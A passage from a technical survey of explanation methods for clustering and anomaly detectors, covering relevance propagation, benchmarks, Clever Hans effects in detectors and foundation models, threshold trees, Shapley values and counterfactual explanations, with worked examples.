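Kauffmann and colleagues varied the stiffness β on six datasets. The value they recommend was usually close to the one that gave the highest AUC, and poor choices mostly reduced the AUC only slightly.

This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the AUC depends only on the order of the features. For the point (1, 1) in the earlier three-centroid example, raising β from 1/24 to 1/2 changes the feature scores from 5.3 and 2.7 to nearly 8 and 0. The order stays the same, so the test would give both explanations the same result, but an analyst reading the second would conclude that feature 2 doesn't matter. For the same reason, neither the AUC nor pixel flipping shows whether the scores add up to the right total or whether a negative sign is justified.

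NEON is fast for k-means. With $K$ clusters and $d$ features, its number of operations is proportional to $Kd$, a tenth of what integrated gradients needs with ten steps. Prediction difference analysis needs about $Kd^2$ operations because it evaluates the model again for each feature. Measurements on the wine data broadly agreed with this. NEON's running time hardly grew with the number of features, while prediction difference analysis with the density model slowed down sharply.

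For kernel k-means with $p$ support vectors per cluster, NEON needs about $Kdp^2$ operations, compared with $10Kdp$ for integrated gradients. The two counts are equal at ten support vectors per cluster, and at 100, NEON would take ten times as long. With the rearranged formula given earlier, the number of operations grows only in proportion to $p$, which would remove this disadvantage.

### Benchmarks from other groups

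All the results so far come from the researchers who developed the methods. As an outside check on NEON, Wand and colleagues retrained neural networks on the correlations that NEON ranked highest in their study of market states. *Advancing climate model interpretability* (2025) uses a similar design to test its own method of attributing anomalies. It reports that training a model on the 20 top-ranked features of one benchmark dataset and the 10 top-ranked features of another gave results comparable to or better than those from supervised rankings. Such tests show that the selected features carry useful information. But a retrained model may use those features differently from the original, so the tests provide little evidence of faithfulness.

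Another approach is to cause the anomalies deliberately. In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) recorded 215 runs of a distributed storage system, each with 171 metrics measured every minute for 18 hours. In many runs they made disks, servers or storage software fail, and they labelled the metrics of the components they had targeted. They then ranked the metrics by their contribution to the score of each of three of the most accurate anomaly detectors, but the rankings were only slightly better than random.

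The experiments did not include one-class SVMs or relevance propagation, but the result is relevant to both. One of the three detectors reconstructs its input, and for a simple autoencoder the propagation scheme described earlier also returns each feature's reconstruction error. Good detection evidently does not guarantee that such scores identify the right features.

The result does not show that the rankings were unfaithful, though. The labels mark the component that failed, but a server failure disturbs metrics throughout the system. If the detector reacted to disturbed metrics outside that component, a faithful explanation would count as wrong. The share of labelled metrics also affects the results. Disk failures, the hardest to locate, involved between 4 and 12 metrics on average. The easiest, simultaneous failures of storage software, involved about 140 of the 171, so even a poor ranking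 would put many correct metrics near the top.

*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) tests WAND, an anomaly detector that produces its own feature scores. In one experiment, Diop creates anomalies by altering a few known features of correlated data. The accuracy of the scores is 1 if the altered features always rank above the others and 0.5 for random rankings.

| Explanation | Independent shifts in single features | Violated correlations |
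|---|---|---|
| WAND, from its directions | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| WAND, from its slopes | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| SHAP | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.50 |

LIME fits a simple linear model around the point to be explained. All four did much worse when the anomaly lay in the combination of features. This is the hard case from the previous section, which the digit experiment did not include.

On 33 real datasets, Diop replaced the most relevant features of each anomaly with their medians and measured how fast the anomaly score fell, then restored the original values and measured how fast it recovered. On a scale where ordering the features at random gives about 0, the better version of WAND reached 0.63, SHAP 0.52 and LIME 0.34. SHAP needed nearly 10,000 evaluations of the detector per explanation, while WAND computed its relevance scores without any.

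This procedure brings back the problem that the 2018 repair solved, because the median of one feature may not fit the point's other values and may make the point more anomalous. The study limits each curve to the range from 0 to the point's original score, which would hide such a rise in the score. WAND's better version also measures deviations from the median, which the test uses as the replacement value, so the comparison probably favours it over SHAP.

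None of these experiments tests whether an explanation helps anyone. Kauffmann and colleagues say that their AUC partly captures understandability, because it rewards explanations in which a few features are enough. But the test involves no human readers, and if the features are dimensions of an abstract embedding, highlighting six of them would be as hard to understand as highlighting 60.

Stanzione and colleagues come closer, but they tested five language models instead of engineers. The models described the anomalies, then repeated the task after being given the list of affected components, as a perfect explanation would provide. This improved the models' ability to identify when the anomaly occurred by 14.4 percentage points and to name its type by 4.7, but made almost no difference to how well they rated its severity. A study with engineers could use the same recordings, provide relevance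 scores for some failures and shuffled scores for others, and compare how quickly the engineers found the failed component.

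## Correct anomaly scores that rest on irrelevant features

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching the unintended gestures of the people around him. In machine learning, a Clever Hans effect occurs when a model makes correct predictions from irrelevant features. *Model Science* (2025) cites an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag common in horse photographs. Ordinary accuracy tests don't detect this, because the test photographs have the same tag.

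### Irrelevant to whom?

The usual definitions of irrelevant features assume a stated task. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) refers to task-irrelevant features that correlate with the target labels, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) refers to confounders with no causal link to the target. For medical images, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) treats any variation unrelated to the patient's true condition as irrelevant.

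An anomaly detector has no such target. If it gives a board a high score because the grain is unusual, the score is correct as a measure of how unusual the board is. The grain is irrelevant only to a factory looking for holes, and the same explanation would be useful to a dealer who sorts boards by grain. The newsgroup clusters that cut across the mailing lists raised the same difficulty.

Whether a detector shows a Clever Hans effect therefore depends on its purpose, which has to come from outside the model. One study supplies that purpose by comparing relevance scores with defect outlines drawn by people. Another also changes something a later user would consider unimportant and checks whether the detector still works.

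### Comparing heatmaps with defect masks

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* trains a kernel density estimator, an autoencoder and a deep one-class network, and explains all three with the three-layer scheme described earlier. It uses two datasets. MNIST-C contains handwritten digits altered in known ways, for example by adding a dotted line. MVTec contains photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials, with a mask that marks the pixels of each defect.

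They measured the effect with a Clever Hans score:

$$\text{Clever Hans score}=\text{detection AUC}-\text{cosine similarity of heatmap and mask}.$$

The detection AUC is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal image, so 50% is chance. The cosine similarity is 100% if the heatmap matches the mask perfectly and 0% if they do not overlap. A high score is meant to show that a detector finds the anomalies but bases its decision on other pixels. The table includes each detector's highest score. The cosine similarities are calculated from the other two columns.

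| Detector | Category | AUC | Cosine similarity | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimator | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Density estimator | Grid | 71.7 | 10.3 | 61.4 |
| Density estimator | Digits with spatter | 44.5 | 13.5 | 31.0 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class network | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |
| Deep one-class network | Digits with a stripe | 100.0 | 40.3 | 59.7 |

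In the heatmaps, most of the density estimator's relevance for a board with small holes fell on the wood's stripes. For a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, the autoencoder's relevance lay on fine details near the edge. For a zipper that had come open, the deep network responded mainly to the border between the fabric and the white background.

The Clever Hans score is hard to interpret because it subtracts a cosine similarity from an AUC. Guessing gives an AUC of 50, but the similarity of a uniform heatmap depends on the size of the defect. It is 10% if the defect covers 1% of the image and 50% if the defect covers 25%. A heatmap that lies entirely on the defect but covers only a quarter of it also reaches 50%, so with perfect detection the Clever Hans score would be 50 even though every relevant pixel belongs to the defect. This could matter for the stripe, where the deep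 network responded to the edges of the added stripe and to how they interact with the digit.

A model can also get a low score because it detects anomalies poorly, even if it relies on irrelevant features. The density estimator's heatmaps match the masks far less well for the grid than for wood, yet the grid gets the lower score because the estimator detects its defects less reliably. Conversely, spatter gets one of the estimator's three highest scores on MNIST-C, although its AUC of 44.5 is worse than guessing and there are hardly any correct predictions that could rest on the wrong features.

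More seriously, the AUC compares images with each other, while the heatmap divides up the total score of a single image. Suppose 100 pixels of wood grain each contribute 1 to the score of every board, and a hole adds 10 more pixels that each contribute 1. Boards with a hole score 110 and intact boards score 100, so the AUC is 100%, entirely because of the hole. But the heatmap's similarity with the mask is only 30%, which gives a Clever Hans score of 70. A fairer test would use a heatmap that divides up only the amount by which an image's score exceeds that of a typical normal image.

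The grain can still cause missed defects in this example. If a new batch of boards has smoother grain that contributes only 90 to the score, a board with a hole scores 100 and falls below the threshold of 105 that worked before.

### A structural cause for each detector

The researchers argue that these effects come from the structure of the detectors. For the density estimator, they start from the observation that distances between random points become more and more alike as the number of dimensions grows. With $N$ training points $x_j$ and stiffness γ, the outlier score is

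$$o(x)=-\frac1\gamma\log\sum_{j=1}^N e^{-\gamma\|x-x_j\|^2}.$$

Each squared distance can be written as the average $\bar d$ plus a deviation $\delta_j$. If the deviations are small, $e^{-\gamma\delta_j}$ is approximately $1-\gamma\delta_j$. The deviations add up to zero, which leaves

$$o(x)\approx \bar d-\frac{\log N}{\gamma}=\|x-\mu\|^2+\text{constant},$$

where μ is the mean of the training data. The estimator would then simply measure how far an image is from the average image. The detection results fit this account. Blurring a digit brings it closer to the average, and the AUC was only 8 for both glass blur and motion blur, so the estimator rated blurred digits as more normal than intact ones.

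The derivation has a gap because the approximation requires $\gamma\delta_j$ to be small, which doesn't follow from the deviations being small compared with the average distance. For example, with 784 independent features of variance 1, the squared distances from a typical new point to the training points average about 1,568 and have a standard deviation of about 69, only 4% of the average. The study chose the kernel width that made held-out normal data most likely, which for these features gives a γ of at least 0.25. A training point one standard deviation closer than average then counts more than ten million times as much as one at the average distance, so the nearest few points determine the score. The approximation holds only for a much wider kernel.

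The conclusion about irrelevant features still holds, because no two boards have the same grain and even the nearest training image differs from a new one almost everywhere. If 10,000 grain pixels each differ by 0.1 and 100 pixels of a hole each differ by 1, each group adds 100 to the squared distance, and half the relevance goes to the grain.

The researchers trace the autoencoder's problem to poor reconstructions. When an unusual image leads to a reconstruction far from any real data, the two can differ in features that have little to do with the anomaly. The contaminated bottle shows a related problem, since the autoencoder apparently reproduced the large stain more easily than some ordinary details near the edge.

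Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that linear autoencoders can reconstruct some anomalies perfectly. If all normal points lie on the line segment between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the autoencoder learns to project every point onto the line through that segment. The point (100, 100) is on this line, so its reconstruction error is zero, although it is far from all normal data. Adding training points from the same segment would not help. Bouman and Heskes also found similar failures in experiments with nonlinear autoencoders.

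The attribution method may be partly responsible for the relevance at the bottle's edge. It treats the reconstruction as constant, which can shift relevance from a faulty feature to an intact one, as an earlier example showed. The autoencoder compresses the whole photograph into 512 numbers, so a stain in the middle could cause errors at the edge. One could check this by retouching the stain and seeing whether the errors at the edge shrink.

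The deep network measures distances between learned features, which may suppress the differences that make an image anomalous. In the stripe example, the stripe reached the border of the image but the relevance did not. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports a related bias in methods that detect inputs unlike a classifier's training data. For a classifier of reddish skin lesions, one such method had an AUC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. The researchers swapped the ink colours in the images to rule out a bias in the dataset. Most of the 40 methods they tested did worse when an artefact looked unlike the region the classifier relies on.

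### Averaging the three detectors

Because each detector has different weaknesses, the 2020 study tried averaging their standardised scores, which the researchers call bagging. They describe the average as a soft version of "at least one detector raises the alarm". That holds only if one score is large enough to outweigh the others. For example, an image that scores 6, 0 and 0 gets the same average as one that scores 2 on all three.

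On MVTec, the combined detector had a lower AUC than the deep network alone but also a lower Clever Hans score, and the researchers rank it first when both measures count. Part of the drop in the Clever Hans score is automatic, because each point of lost AUC lowers it by a point if the heatmaps stay the same. The deep network was by far the strongest component, with an average AUC of 88 over the 15 categories, compared with 64 for the density estimator and 63 for the autoencoder. However, the deep network had the benefit of a validation set that contained some anomalies.

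The combined heatmaps covered more kinds of features and overlapped more often with the defects, but they were still far from matching the masks. The researchers expect this broader range of features to help the detector generalise, but they did not test it on data recorded under different conditions, which would have given the most direct evidence.

### Reading relevance by frequency

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues ran such a test in their 2024 preprint. They kept the five MVTec categories in which their distance-based detector, D2Neighbors, did well: bottle, capsule, pill, toothbrush and wood. Much of the relevance in the pixel heatmaps fell on the defects, which was mostly reassuring. But a noticeable part was spread over the background, and the heatmaps did not show why.

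To find out, they also divided the relevance by spatial frequency, using the added layer mentioned earlier. Low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness across an image, and high frequencies describe fine detail and noise. The layer applies the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns $v_k$, one per frequency, and then the inverse transform. They could therefore propagate relevance back only as far as the frequencies, which gives a score for each frequency instead of each pixel.

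The patterns are orthogonal and have length 1, so a squared distance splits exactly:

$$\|x-u_j\|^2=\sum_k\bigl(v_k^\top(x-u_j)\bigr)^2.$$

The relevance of frequency $k$ follows the rule given earlier for pixels, with $v_k^\top(x-u_j)$ in place of the pixel difference:

$$R_k=\sum_j\frac{\bigl(v_k^\top(x-u_j)\bigr)^2}{\epsilon+\|x-u_j\|^2}\,R_j.$$

A similar formula scores every combination of pixel and frequency, so one can draw a separate heatmap for each frequency band.

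Assigning relevance to frequencies can distinguish differences that look identical in a pixel heatmap. For example, in a row of four pixels, a new image might differ from a training image by (1, 1, 1, 1) or by (1, −1, 1, −1). Both give the same pixel heatmap, because every squared difference is 1. By frequency, all the relevance in the first case belongs to the lowest component, overall brightness, while 85% in the second case belongs to the highest.

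In the MVTec images, the defects appeared mostly at middle frequencies. The background relevance came largely from high-frequency details, such as specks on the pills, stripes in the wood and individual hairs of the toothbrushes.

### Changing how the images are resized

Because the detector relied on fine detail, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues tested it on images resized by a different method. The original photographs have to be shrunk to the detector's input of 224 by 224 pixels. During training, the resizing program picked single pixels from the large image, which preserves noise. To simulate deployment, the team used a program that averages neighbouring pixels, a technique called antialiasing. The new images look better to a person and show the same defects.

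The F1 score measures performance by combining the share of flagged products that are defective with the share of defective products that the detector flags. The F1 score of D2Neighbors fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. With less noise, the images were closer to the training data, so their anomaly scores dropped and more defects stayed below the threshold.

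To fix this, they added a layer that blurs every image before it reaches the detector, during training and use. They also varied how D2Neighbors adds up pixel differences, and tested PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector. PatchCore uses features from a pretrained network to compare small regions of an image with stored normal regions, and scores the image by its most unusual region.

| Detector | Original | New resizing | Original, with blur | New resizing, with blur |
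|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Higher powers give more weight to a few large differences than to many small ones. In the wood example, the hole would account for 9% of the score with absolute differences, 50% with squares and 99% with fourth powers. This agrees with the order of the averages, but the individual categories vary. Compared with squares, fourth powers lost less F1 on capsules and wood but more on bottles, pills and toothbrushes. Antialiasing can weaken real defects as well as noise, which the researchers suggest as a reason for PatchCore's drop from 0.89 to 0.64 on toothbrushes, where the defects are very thin bent hairs.

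The high F1 scores may also overstate how well the detectors work. An F1 of 0.92 with 4% of defects missed implies that roughly 88% of the alarms were correct. If 80% of the test images showed defects, about half of the flawless products would have triggered an alarm, and a detector that flagged every image would reach an F1 of 0.89. The increase in missed defects is therefore more informative than the change in F1.

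F1 scores at a fixed threshold also do not show how the detector failed. After the change, it may still rank defective products above flawless ones, but with all scores shifted downwards, in which case a new threshold would fix it. If it no longer ranks them correctly, no threshold can help. The blur layer raised PatchCore's F1 from 0.92 to 0.97 even on the original images, which is some evidence that fine detail hurt the ranking itself.

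Efe and Temizel (2026) separate the two failures in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*. They tested detectors of missing, extra or wrongly combined parts on test images that were left unchanged, darkened or shrunk within the frame. SALAD's AUC fell from 96.4 to 62.3, and 23.3 of the 34.1 points were lost only because scores from different conditions were mixed. CSAD's AUC fell from 97.7 to 68.1, and 22.7 of the 29.6 points were still lost when all images shared the same condition. Monitoring the lighting and adjusting the threshold could therefore help SALAD much more than CSAD.

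Other recent work confirms that good benchmark results are weak evidence of how well a model handles such changes. *Kaputt* (Höfer, Henning and colleagues, 2025) describes MVTec as saturated, with AUCs of up to 99.9%. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), synthetic changes such as noise, blur and shifts in perspective reduced PatchCore's average AUC on several industrial datasets from 91.6% to 74.4%. *SPARC* (2026) cites an even larger gap, from 99.1% on MVTec to 71.0% on AeBAD-S, a dataset with changes in background, lighting and viewpoint, but cautions that the two datasets also differ in products, defects and general difficulty.

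The blur layer was designed for one kind of change and would not help with a darker image. It could also hide defects that exist only in fine detail, although there was no sign of this in the five categories. *NFAD* (2026) proposes a more flexible remedy. It estimates the directions in which a detector's features move when recording conditions change but the content stays the same, then removes those directions without retraining the detector. Efe and Temizel instead trained a classifier on normal images and artificially created faults. Its AUC fell only from 93.2 to 92.5, although its training included no darkened or shrunken images.

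None of these remedies requires a heatmap, and heatmaps would not reveal every weakness. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that attribution can miss sensitivity to geometric transformations. If a detector reacts to an object's size, its heatmap might highlight the right object, but the detector might still fail when the camera moves back.

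### Shared text in pairs of images

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues also looked for the effect in foundation models, which turn an image into a list of features that many applications can use. They explained why such a model represents two images as similar, where similarity is the sum of the products of matching features. They used BiLRP, which runs LRP on each feature in both images and multiplies the results to score every pair of input regions, one from each image. Suppose a feature has the value 3 in one X-ray, with 2 from a printed label and 1 from the lung, and the value 2 in another, all from a label. The product of 6 splits into 4 for the two labels and 2 for the lung with the second label.

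In PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, the similarity between X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from text printed on the images. A classifier built on its features reached a class-balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of 25 COVID-negative images (40%) from a collection with mixed sources. The general-purpose model CLIP likewise matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. Inserting such a logo into every test image reduced the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%, and more than half of the classifier's errors were trucks misclassified as garbage trucks. Removing the five feature maps that responded most to text restored the accuracy to 85.0%.

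### Is the model to blame, or the data?

Both studies conclude that the effect in unsupervised learning comes more from the models than from the data. The horse classifier used the copyright tag because its training data linked the tag to the label "horse", but a detector trained only on normal images has no labels that a feature could be linked to.

The evidence supports this conclusion fairly well for anomaly detectors. The density estimator and the autoencoder were trained on the same digits, yet their AUCs for glass blur were 8.0 and 99.4. Switching from absolute differences to fourth powers changed how badly the new resizing affected D2Neighbors, even though the training images stayed the same. Bouman and Heskes's diagonal example shows a failure that more data of the same kind could not fix.

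The evidence is weaker for foundation models. CLIP relied on the logo while SimCLR and BarlowTwins did not, but CLIP learned from captioned internet images, so its data differed as well as its training method. The data also contributed to errors in the later applications. SimCLR and BarlowTwins represented pictures of fish mainly by the people holding them, and Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues attribute many of the resulting misclassifications to people appearing more often with certain species.

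More models have been compared in pathology. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) found that the distances between images in such models depend mainly on traces of the hospital where each image was made. Standardising the colours of the tissue stains did not remove these traces. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of 20 pathology models. Their robustness to differences between hospitals ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and correlated with the amount of training data (correlation 0.69). This suggests that data matter too, although models with more training data may also be larger or newer. Separating the causes would require training one algorithm on collections with and without the artefact, and several algorithms on the same collection.

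A third explanation is that both lack the necessary information. A detector cannot learn from normal boards alone whether fine grain matters to a factory. A supervised model can learn to ignore the grain because its labels don't depend on it. Researchers supplied the same knowledge by hand through the blur layer, after comparing the relevance scores with the defect masks.

This makes it harder to decide where to repair a model. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues recommend correcting the foundation model itself, so that nobody has to fix every application separately. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) does this for ten pathology models, whose users broadly agree that the hospital's scanner should not matter. Users of general-purpose models have no such agreement about which features are irrelevant. Someone classifying trucks should ignore text in an image, but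 someone reading street signs needs it. People in an image are irrelevant to identifying a fish but matter for many other tasks. Removing text features from CLIP can also damage its other abilities. When the researchers removed 20 feature maps instead of five, accuracy on ordinary truck images fell from 85.2% to 81.2%.

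## Other ways to explain a cluster or an anomaly

Relevance scores divide a number among features. Other methods provide a simple rule, find a change that would alter the result, or explain models that output neither clusters nor anomaly scores.

The table lists each method's output for the point (1, 1) to show how much the methods differ. The k-means model has centroids at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the one-class SVM has the same two points as equally weighted support vectors, with σ = 1.

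| Question | Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this cluster and not the other? | Relevance scores | 8 | 0 |
| Which simple rule leads to this cluster? | Threshold tree | at most 2 | not used |
| What is the smallest change that moves the point to the other cluster? | Counterfactual | +1 | 0 |
| What makes the point unusual? | Relevance scores | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| What makes it more unusual than the most typical point? | Shapley values | 0.48 | 0.50 |
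| What is the smallest change that lowers its outlierness to 1.2? | Counterfactual | −0.28 | −0.29 |
| What produces its representation? | Label-free attribution | 1 | 1 |

### Threshold trees

k-means assigns a point to a cluster by comparing it with every centroid on every feature. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues, 2020) replaces this comparison with a small decision tree in which each node compares one feature with a threshold. A tree for $k$ clusters has $k$ leaves and $k-1$ cuts, so an explanation uses at most $k-1$ features, however many the data have.

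The Iterative Mistake Minimization (IMM) algorithm starts from a finished clustering and labels each point with its nearest centroid. It considers every cut on a single feature that leaves at least one centroid on each side. A point counts as a mistake if the cut separates it from its own centroid, and IMM picks the cut with the fewest mistakes. It sets aside the points it separated from their centroids and repeats the search within each part until every part contains only one label.

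In the two-centroid example, the cut "feature 1 at most 2" reproduces the k-means clusters exactly. With a third centroid at (0, 6), IMM might cut feature 1 at 2 and then, among the points at or below that value, cut feature 2 at 3. The tree would put the point (3, 5) in the cluster of (4, 0) because its first feature exceeds 2. But k-means assigns the point to (0, 6), because its squared distance to that centroid is 10, compared with 26 to (4, 0). The rule therefore describes exactly how the tree assigns the point but doesn't explain the k-means assignment.

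An ordinary decision tree trained on the cluster labels can fail badly. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two clusters of 500 points each, around (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and a third cluster of only two points, at (−2, v) and (2, v). A standard algorithm such as ID3 separates the two large clusters first, which also splits the small one. With only three leaves, one of the two outlying points must then share a leaf with 500 distant points. At v = 100, this adds nearly 10,000 to the k-means cost, whereas the small cluster contributes only 8 if kept together. IMM would split on the second feature first and make no mistakes.

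Even the best tree can have a higher k-means cost than the best clustering. For the six points (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and their negatives, the best two clusters separate the first three points from their negatives, at a cost of 4. Any cut on a single feature puts one point in the wrong cluster and raises the cost to 7.5, almost twice as much. The price of explainability is the worst such ratio over all datasets. For two clusters, Dasgupta and colleagues prove that it is at most 4, and their examples with many features approach 3.

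For more clusters, *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta, Pittu and colleagues, 2023) has the best results. It also covers k-medians, which adds up absolute differences instead of squared distances.

| Bound on the price for $k$ clusters | k-medians | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for IMM (2020) | proportional to $k$ | proportional to $k^2$ |
| Best upper bound (2023) | $1+H_{k-1}$ | proportional to $k\ln\ln k$ |
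| Lower bound | about $\ln k$ | proportional to $k$ |

Here $H_{k-1}$ is the sum $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{k-1}$, so the k-medians bound for eight clusters is 3.6. This bound is essentially the best possible for large $k$, while a small gap remains between the known upper and lower bounds for k-means. Argov and Wagner still gave these bounds as the state of the art in 2025.

The k-medians bound comes from a simple algorithm that picks cuts uniformly at random among those that separate centres. Suppose a point lies at the origin, its own centre is at distance 1 along one feature, and another centre is at distance $D$ along a second feature. A random cut separates the point from its own centre with probability $1/(D+1)$, which leaves it assigned to the other centre, at distance $D$ instead of 1. The expected distance to its assigned centre is $2D/(D+1)$, which never exceeds 2, the bound for two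 clusters. K-means uses squared distances, so assignment to the other centre contributes $D^2$, and the expected squared distance grows without limit as $D$ increases. K-means therefore needs a more careful choice of cuts.

These are worst cases, and Gupta and colleagues note that practical data often allow good trees. Finding the best tree is also hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a tree whose cost is within a factor of about $\frac12\ln k$ of the best tree's cost for every dataset.

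It is also unclear what such a tree explains. Dasgupta and colleagues present it as a clustering that is explainable by design, while *Interpretable Clustering Ensemble* (2025) lists IMM among the methods that explain a clustering afterwards. A low cost is enough if the tree is used as a new clustering, but a tree that explains k-means must also put the point in question in the same cluster as k-means does, which the total cost does not show. A user can check this for any point by computing its nearest centroid.

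More flexible trees reduce the disagreement. According to Argov and Wagner, one extended definition can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, though the result is arguably harder to understand. *Interpretable clustering via optimal multi-way decision trees* (2026) continues this line of work and still describes research on interpretable clustering as limited. Another common practice is to train a classifier on the cluster labels and explain the classifier. This assumes that tools for explaining predictions also reveal the patterns that characterise clusters. *Beyond Feature Importance* (2026) points out that nobody has systematically validated this assumption.

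### Shapley values for anomaly scores

Shapley values require a stand-in for missing features and, as in the deletion tests, a fixed value such as the mean may itself look anomalous. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, instead choose the replacement that makes the anomaly score $e$ as low as possible near the point:

$$v(S)=\min_{y\,:\,y_S=x_S} e(y).$$

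Here $v(S)$ measures how anomalous the features in $S$ are even when all the others fit them as well as they can.

In the SVM example, the lowest possible outlierness is 0.693. Fixing feature 1 at 1 raises the minimum to 1.175, fixing feature 2 at 1 raises it to 1.193, and fixing both gives the point's full score of 1.675. The Shapley values are therefore 0.48 and 0.50, which add up to the excess over the most typical point. The relevance scores of 0.52 and 0.49 have a similar total and leave the remaining 0.66 of the score unassigned.

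The distant support vector at (4, 0) reverses the order of the two features. The propagation rule compares the point with both support vectors and adds some relevance for the large difference in feature 1. In the Shapley calculation, the same support vector slightly lowers the contribution of feature 1, because a value of 1 is slightly closer to it than a value of 0.

Choosing the most favourable replacement can hide the faulty feature. This happens with the earlier autoencoder that reconstructs two normally equal features as their average. At the point (3, 1), whose first feature should have been 1, Shapley values with (1, 1) as a fixed reference point correctly attributed the anomaly to the first feature alone. Under Takeishi and Kawahara's definition, a first value of 3 counts as normal on its own because a second value of 3 would fit it perfectly, and each feature gets a score of 1. The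 fixed reference point works here only because it contains the correct value, which an analyst usually doesn't know.

For six features, the exact calculation needs 64 minimisations. Takeishi and Kawahara reduce this to seven, one with no feature fixed and one for each single feature, and average the results to approximate the other subsets. They consider this practical for up to about 500 features. A penalty keeps the replacements close to the original values, but it divides by the square of each original value, so it is undefined when a feature's value is zero, as it is for an absent word.

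In one experiment, the researchers changed a single feature of normal points and checked how highly each method ranked that feature. Their method came first or tied for first among four Shapley-type methods in 15 of the 24 combinations of six datasets and four detectors. Its results varied a great deal between detectors. On a dataset with 166 features, its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the changed feature always comes first, was 0.95 for a mixture of Gaussians but 0.38 for a deep model. On a network-intrusion dataset, scoring each feature by itself did much better than their method for the Gaussian mixture, with 0.87 against 0.56. The researchers made the changes independently of the other features, which favours scoring each feature by itself.

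*A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) is closer to the propagation methods. Like propagation from support vectors, it compares a point with nearby normal cases instead of an overall average, in this case by applying integrated gradients from the nearest normal baseline point. In tests on building-ventilation equipment and flight recordings, it identified the responsible features with smaller errors than SHAP and LIME.

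### Attributions that ignore the deviation

Idé and Abe (2023) prove in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* that LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients can be "deviation-agnostic", meaning that they give the same explanation whether or not anything is wrong.

Their proofs concern regression. Suppose a model predicts a building's energy use $y$ from measurements $x$, and the anomaly is the gap $f(x)-y$ between the prediction and the meter reading. This gap has the same slope as $f$ along any input, so $y$ drops out of integrated gradients. It also cancels in the differences that make up a Shapley value, and LIME absorbs it into the constant term of its linear model.

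For example, the model $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$ predicts 3 at the point (1, 1). With zero as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values give the inputs scores of 2 and 1, whether the meter actually reads 3 or 8. Idé and Abe's "likelihood compensation" instead looks for a small correction to the inputs that makes the reading as likely as possible. If the reading is 8, the smallest such correction raises $x_1$ by 2 and $x_2$ by 1. If the reading is 3, no correction is needed and both scores are zero.

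These proofs do not apply to the relevance scores of a one-class SVM. Those scores already include the deviation through the differences $x_i-u_{j,i}$, so there is no separate observation $y$ that could cancel. If the model has a single support vector and the point coincides with it, every feature scores zero.

The alarm threshold ρ, however, behaves like $y$. It does not affect the slopes of the excess $\log\rho-\log g(x)$, so for a fixed reference point, integrated gradients and Shapley values of this excess would be the same for every threshold. The objection therefore applies to explanations of why the alarm went off.

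Changing the anomaly score to the squared gap only partly solves the problem in regression. It stops $y$ from cancelling, but with the linear model above, the two inputs would still share the total in the ratio 2 to 1 for every reading, so the explanation would be no better at showing which input was wrong.

### The smallest change that alters the result

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a point that would change the model's output. Vardakas, Pitoura and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering*, derive an exact formula for two k-means clusters. The new point lies where the shortest path from $x$ meets the boundary. In terms of the difference $h_k$ between the squared distances to the two centroids, it is

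$$z=x+\frac{h_k}{2\|\mu_k-\mu_c\|^2}\,(\mu_k-\mu_c).$$

For the point (1, 1), $h_k$ is 8 and the squared distance between the centroids is 16. The formula adds a quarter of (4, 0) to the point, which gives (2, 1).

Vardakas and colleagues also let the user fix features, such as a person's age, so that the formula moves only the free ones. If feature 1 is fixed in the example, no counterfactual exists, because feature 2 does not affect the assignment. Another setting places the new point inside the target cluster instead of exactly on the boundary.

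In the two-centroid example, the relevance scores and the counterfactual both single out feature 1, but the two methods can disagree. Suppose the centroids are (0, 0) and (4, 4), and the point is (2, 0). The relevance scores are 0 and 16, because the first feature is halfway between the centroids and the second matches the point's own centroid. The counterfactual is (3, 1), which raises both features equally. The relative size of these changes depends only on how far apart the centroids are in each feature, while the relevance scores also depend on the point's current values.

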